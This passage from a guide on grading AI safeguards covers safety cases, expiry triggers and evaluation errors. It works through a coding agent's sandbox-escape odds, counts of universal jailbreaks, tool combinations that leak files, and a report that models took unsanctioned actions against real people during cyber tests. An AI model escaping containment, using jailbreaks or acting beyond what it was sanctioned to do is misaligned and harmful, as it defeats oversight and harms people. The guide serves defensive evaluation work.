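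A safety case is much more ambitious. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries where failures can kill people, such as car making, have since adopted the method.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a case that a hypothetical AI assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of risk. The adversary is a novice with less than $30,000. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests and record how long it takes. The developer then estimates how many novices would spend that much time, and how much harm they could do.

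Clymer and colleagues break the main claim into smaller ones that a critic can dispute separately. For example, the testers must be more competent than the novices, the model must behave in tests as it does in use, and the developer must be able to correct a growing risk within a month. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month period only as an illustration.

A grade card lists evidence without arguing that it is enough. Writing the argument can expose a gap that the card hides. Suppose the coding company moves all its sessions to the virtual machine and wants to claim that the outsider has less than a 5% chance of success. Its supporting claims might be:

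- every route out of a session goes through the hypervisor, which an automatic check of the network confirms each day
- the testers were at least as capable as the outsider
- about a quarter of the outsider's 500 attempts, or 123, would both take over the agent and get past a permission prompt
- none of those 123 attempts is likely to break the hypervisor.

"Moderate" was a fair label for the company's tests, but they don't support its last claim. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the chance of an escape is 1% per run, and at that rate 123 attempts would have a 71% chance of at least one success. The company would need about 7,200 clean runs to lower that 71% to 5%, or some other kind of evidence about the hypervisor.

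Feakins and colleagues discuss Greenblatt's objection that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper case collects evidence about risk throughout a system's life, from early development until it goes out of service. They believe much of the work on AI safety cases has neglected this by concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. In aerospace, they argue, a system is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. They warn that a badly made case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company already wanted to do.

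The warning applies to any argument a company writes after making its decision. Letting outsiders attack a draft before the decision would help. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends sharing the justification with relevant third parties for review and critique. A full safety case is worth the effort when failure could cause severe harm. For most office tools, a pass mark to reject the worst products and a grade card for the rest should be enough.

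### Expiry dates and triggers

Each grade needs an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner. An expiry date alone isn't enough because new models don't arrive on schedule. Suppose notably stronger models appear at random, once every four months on average. The chance that at least one appears within *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/4), which is 78% for a six-month grade. Even a one-month grade would have a 22% chance of going out of date early.

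For friction, the depreciation rule gives the date when the adversary will be able to afford an attack, and the company has to finish repairs before then. The measure in the earlier example cost $8,000 to defeat and would become affordable after 15 months. If a repair takes a month, the company has to start by month 14. Clymer and colleagues require the developer to forecast risk a month ahead for the same reason.

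A new model can raise a grade in one domain and lower it in another. Timm and colleagues report that an expert's list of jailbreaks produced ten universal ones for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains they tested, the list produced a similar or greater number on the newer model. A company that kept its old grade for the new model would have underrated its protection against biological misuse and might have overrated its protection elsewhere.

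New tools matter because an agent can combine them with old ones. A tool that reads confidential files and a tool that sends messages may each be harmless alone, but an agent with both can leak the files. OpenAI notes that an update may give a read-only connection the ability to write, and advises companies to block new functions until somebody has reviewed them.

Configuration is the easiest trigger to automate. A program can compare the current settings with the ones the testers attacked and suspend the affected row of the card when they differ. The company should treat a suspended row as absent until somebody repeats the test. It can start with little effort by rerunning the best earlier attacks and seeing whether a stronger model now breaks more of the weakened copies.

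Incidents should also prompt a new test. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute changed its evaluation procedures after models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during its cyber tests.

The company should decide in advance what it will do when a grade falls or expires, because otherwise it may discuss the change without acting on it. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that setting thresholds on safeguard measurements allows transparent decisions about deployment. The coding company might set a rule that the agent loses access to the company's most valuable code whenever the overall label drops below moderate.

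### Common errors in published grades

Many published grades don't name an adversary. "Our sandbox is secure" could mean it would stop a careless model, or it could mean it would stop an intelligence agency, and each buyer will imagine the adversary they are worried about.

A success rate reported without the attacker's budget is nearly as unhelpful, because a filter that "blocks 99% of attacks" may not stop an adversary who keeps trying. The vendor needs to say how many attempts were made, what they cost and whether the attacker could adapt.

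"No bypass found" may describe an afternoon's work or a year's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives readers a better idea of the effort by reporting that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two models "below an estimated $14,000", although some might wrongly infer that FAR.AI found one for a little more. The company with the coding agent could avoid that misreading by writing that three testers stopped after 360 hours without escaping the container.

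Companies also often grade their own products. Their staff know the design well, which can make them very good testers, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, acknowledges that organizational biases may give internal teams blind spots. The AI Security Institute recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess the developer's. Outside testers have interests too, since a dramatic failure attracts attention and customers. FAR.AI sent its full report to the AI companies for factual corrections before publishing, which let the people with the most reason to find mistakes look for them. Anyone who publishes a grade should at least say who ran the tests and who paid for them.

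### What enterprise guidance asks for

In its August 2026 guide for companies that deploy agents, OpenAI recommends much of the same procedure. It asks security teams to list what each agent can reach, work out how much harm remains possible with the controls in place, and test those controls with malicious instructions hidden in otherwise useful material. It also asks for evidence that a control worked at the boundary where the harm would occur. OpenAI warns that controls that hinder legitimate work can push people toward less supervised tools, which is a good reason to record the burden on users.

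The guide doesn't ask companies to state an attacker's budget, count attempts or set an expiry date. A company could follow its checklist by trying a few malicious documents, seeing the controls hold and approving the agent. That would be a reasonable check for mistakes and simple attacks, but it wouldn't show whether the controls could withstand 500 attempts by an outsider.

The checklist calls for a new review when an agent gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments. These are all changes on the company's side, so an attacker getting a better model would not prompt a review. A company that uses the guide can fix this by adding a line to its checklist that calls for repeating the container and virtual machine tests whenever a notably stronger model becomes available to the adversary on the card.
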